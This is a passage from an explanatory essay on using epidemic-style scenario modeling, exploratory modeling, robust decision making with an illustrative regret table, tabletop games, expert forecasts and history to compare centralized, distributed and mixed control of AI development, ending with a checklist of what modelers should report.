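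A conditional projection can be inaccurate because the scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about its consequences. To separate these causes, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) selected the scenarios closest to reality and dropped all the weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

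Combining the teams' models made the projections much more accurate. The hub's 95% ranges for deaths should have contained the actual number 95% of the time. The combined ranges did so 78% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single model. The combined projections of deaths scored 58% better than a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their current level.

The hub was less successful at projecting whether the numbers would rise, fall or stay flat. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it correctly projected only 24% of the increases. Unforeseen variants invalidated the assumptions of seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

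Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the hub correctly projected the differences between scenarios, although they point out that these differences are what matter when a government chooses a measure. Two of the hub's rounds informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* notes that counterfactual scenarios are especially hard to evaluate afterward, and suggests building scenarios around quantities that people can eventually measure.

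An earlier project focused on ranking policies. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 teams when a typical American county of 100,000 people should reopen its nonessential workplaces in 2020. The teams used 17 models, five of which simulated individuals. Their estimates varied widely, but they mostly agreed on the ranking. Staying closed for six months was best for public health, and reopening immediately was worst. In the combined results, the median number of infections was 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed and 48,100 if they all reopened immediately.

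Shea and colleagues then found 84 similar counties that had kept restrictions in place. Those counties reported a median of 48 deaths, compared with a projected 73, and the middle half of the projections ran from 12 to 228. This was a reasonable check of one forecast, but they didn't make the same comparison for the three reopening strategies, so they didn't test the ranking.

The models' results probably agreed partly because all the models included the well-established assumption that people who meet less often infect each other less often. The AI race models have no equally well-established assumption to build on, as the conflict between Polborn's two models shows.

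The teams also had to agree on what the options meant. In the first round, they disagreed widely about how many days workplaces would be closed under the policy of keeping them closed, because they counted from different dates and one team weighted partial closures differently. After a discussion, they all answered 184 days. The same confusion could easily arise over "centralized AI", which is a much vaguer phrase than "closed workplaces".

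### Looking for failures instead of forecasts

Some analysts use models without treating any run as a forecast. Bankes called this exploratory modeling in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) and developed the idea in a journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). When nobody can validate a model by experiment, analysts have no reason to rely on only one. They build many plausible models and use each run to see what a set of assumptions implies.

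The result is an argument that people can inspect without trusting the computer. One useful method is to set every doubtful assumption in favor of one option. If a single AI project still looked more dangerous than several, even assuming honest leaders, excellent security and no reaction from China, the case against it would be strong. An analyst can also look for the worst cases, or for the conditions under which the choice makes no difference. Bankes stresses that people must judge from outside the model whether any of these findings apply to the real problem.

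In an example from fishing, Edmonds and ní Aodha simulated an evolving ecosystem 20 times at each of several catch levels. The average catch was highest when boats tried to take 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run. The number of fish rose and fell unpredictably even without fishing, and heavier fishing made it more likely that a low point would end in extinction. The simulation shows a danger that a manager who looked only at average catches would miss, though it does not predict what will happen in any real sea.

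A modeler of AI control could search in the same way for runs in which a usually safe arrangement ends in disaster, and identify what they have in common. Edmonds and ní Aodha recommend using such findings to plan for failures and design early warning signs. For example, if most simulated coups came after a project's leaders had stopped outside inspections, a government could treat any restriction on inspectors as a reason to intervene.

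Robust decision making turns this kind of search into a method for choosing a policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests rather than what the long-term future will bring. Analysts simulate each of several policies in many plausible futures. They then identify the conditions that make a policy fail, revise it and try again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing policies to improve decisions rather than predictions.

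The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another policy would be better in the most likely one. Lempert (2015) also recommends policies that change as new information arrives. For example, a government could keep several AI projects separate for now and agree in advance on what evidence would lead it to merge them. That plan works only if the government can still merge the projects when the evidence arrives, and splitting up a merged project might be even harder than merging separate ones.

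### A worked example

Regret is a common measure for comparing policies across futures. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy available in that future.

The numbers below are invented to show the method. The mixed arrangement has several licensed developers and one inspector who can halt any of them. Each cell gives the risk of catastrophe and, in brackets, the regret in percentage points.

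| Future | Centralized | Distributed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier than defense, and leaders show restraint | 8% (0) | 35% (27) | 16% (8) |
| Attack is easier than defense, and leaders abuse their power | 38% (14) | 37% (13) | 24% (0) |
| Defense is easier than attack, and leaders show restraint | 8% (2) | 6% (0) | 7% (1) |
| Defense is easier than attack, and leaders abuse their power | 38% (30) | 8% (0) | 15% (7) |
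| Largest regret | 30 | 27 | 8 |

The mixed arrangement is the best choice in only one of the four futures, but its risk is never more than 8 points above the lowest available. Someone who wants to avoid large mistakes would therefore choose it. People can choose it on these grounds without agreeing on how likely each future is.

Someone with a firm view about the likelihoods might choose differently. If there is a 50% chance that leaders will abuse their power, the distributed arrangement has a lower average risk than the mixed one as long as there is less than a 20% chance that attack is easier.

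The table can also show what to investigate next. It assumes that abuse of power adds 8 points to the risk under the mixed arrangement and 30 under the centralized one. The mixed arrangement has the lowest maximum regret until abuse adds 28 points to its risk. A government considering this arrangement could therefore focus on whether the inspector would have real power to stop a developer and whether developers could corrupt the inspector.

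### Who chooses the futures and the outcome

The result of robust decision making still depends on the analyst's judgment about which futures to include, so two analysts could choose different arrangements and both honestly describe their choice as robust. In the example, an analyst who found it implausible that attack is easier than defense would leave out the two futures where it is, and the distributed arrangement would then have no regret. An analyst who left out the two futures with abusive leaders would reduce the centralized arrangement's largest regret to 2 points, the lowest of the three.

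The choice of outcome measure affects the ranking just as much. Counting only accidents would leave out abuse of power and make centralized control look best. In the study by Shea and colleagues, ranking strategies by days of closure instead of infections reversed their order. The median number of patients in the hospital at the peak was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after cases peaked, but a county with 200 beds had an 11% risk of running out if workplaces stayed closed and a 34% risk if they reopened.

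Using many models reduces reliance on any one modeler's judgment, but someone still has to choose the models and decide how to combine them. Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022) show in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* that one extreme prediction can determine which action an average selects. Suppose the rule is to choose the second of two actions if the predicted outcome is 25 or more, and four models predict 0, 10, 20 and 200. The average is 57.5, so the rule selects the second action, even though three of the four predictions are below 25.

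Their alternative is to have each model rank the policies and then count the rankings as votes. This also avoids comparing numbers that the models define differently. But the rankings became less reliable when Probert and colleagues added models that always favored one action. Some voting rules were less affected than others.

Probert and colleagues favor an open invitation to modelers, because anyone who selects the models introduces their biases. For AI policy, an open invitation would let companies and governments submit models that support their interests. Several teams could also submit versions of the same race model, so the same assumptions would be counted several times.

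### Games, experts and history

Governments can also compare arrangements without a computer model, by running tabletop exercises in which people play companies or governments and respond to each other's moves. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI development. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was often crucial.

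Players in tabletop exercises can invent moves that no modeler has put into the rules, which is a major advantage. However, facilitators usually decide whether a move succeeds, so their beliefs affect the outcome. Comparing two arrangements also takes many games. If 30% of games ended in disaster under one arrangement and 50% under the other, each would need about 46 games for the gap to be twice its standard error. Tabletop exercises are therefore better for discovering possible failures than for measuring how often they happen. A modeler could add the players' most surprising moves to a simulation and then run it thousands of times.

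Expert forecasts at least produce probabilities, but experts disagree greatly about AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter questions. Months of discussion did not close the gap. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but experts had given it an average chance of 8.6% of doing so by then, and superforecasters 2.3%.

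Asking experts about each arrangement separately creates another problem. Suppose governments would merge their AI projects only after a terrifying accident. An expert could then correctly say that disaster is more likely in worlds with a merger, even if merging would make those worlds safer. Researchers need to ask what would happen if a government imposed the merger under today's conditions.

Historical cases involve real people with real power, which neither games nor simulations can offer. The Manhattan Project was centralized and heavily guarded, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The project lost its original purpose when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb, but work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. These events challenge the common arguments that a single AI project would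 be more secure and could stop when stopping was wise. But this is one wartime project, and an analyst who looked for cases supporting those arguments would find some.

An agent-based model has an advantage over all three methods when an argument has many interacting steps, because the program applies every assumption consistently. A historian or a forecaster can contradict themselves without noticing. History, experts and games are still among the best sources for the model's assumptions.

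### What modelers should report

Poor communication can make an uncertain model harmful. Edmonds and ní Aodha describe how Canadian fisheries scientists overestimated the stock of northern cod by up to a factor of two. Inshore fishermen had warned throughout the 1980s that the cod were in trouble, but the official models showed a growing stock. In 1992, the government banned cod fishing off Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs in a day.

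Modelers already have a standard format for describing agent-based models, the ODD protocol (short for "Overview, Design concepts, Details"), which Volker Grimm and colleagues published in 2006. A complete description lets other researchers rebuild a model, but a government needs to know more than that before acting on the results. A simulation offered as advice on who should control AI should come with at least the following:

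1. A statement of the decision it is meant to inform, and an exact description of each arrangement. This should cover who owns the systems, who can use them and who can stop them, as well as how the world would get from today's arrangement to the new one.
2. The outcome measures, chosen before the main runs. The modelers should report accidents, abuse of power and any other harms separately before combining them, and explain the weights they used.
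3. A list of the assumptions that affect the arrangements differently, with the evidence for each one. These errors will not cancel, so readers should see them first.
4. The difference between the arrangements in matched runs, including its average, its spread and how often it changes sign.
5. The results of the robustness tests described earlier, including the ones the model failed.
6. Every model and set of futures the team considered, who selected them, and why the team left any out.
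7. The conditions under which the recommended arrangement does worse than the alternatives, stated as prominently as the recommendation.
8. A comparison with a simple calculation, such as the formula for at least one failure among several projects, to show what the simulated interactions add.
9. The code and data, and for language-model agents also the exact model versions and prompts. If publishing some details would help attackers, independent reviewers should have access to them.
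10. Some predictions that people can check within a year or two, such as how developers will change their testing after a rival's release.
11. The source of the funding, and any interest the funders or modelers have in the result.

Modelers should also put the main limitation in the same sentence as the main result, because officials and journalists may repeat only that sentence. "One project was safer in 70% of the futures we simulated, none of which included a leader who ignored the law" is much harder to misuse than "one project is safer".
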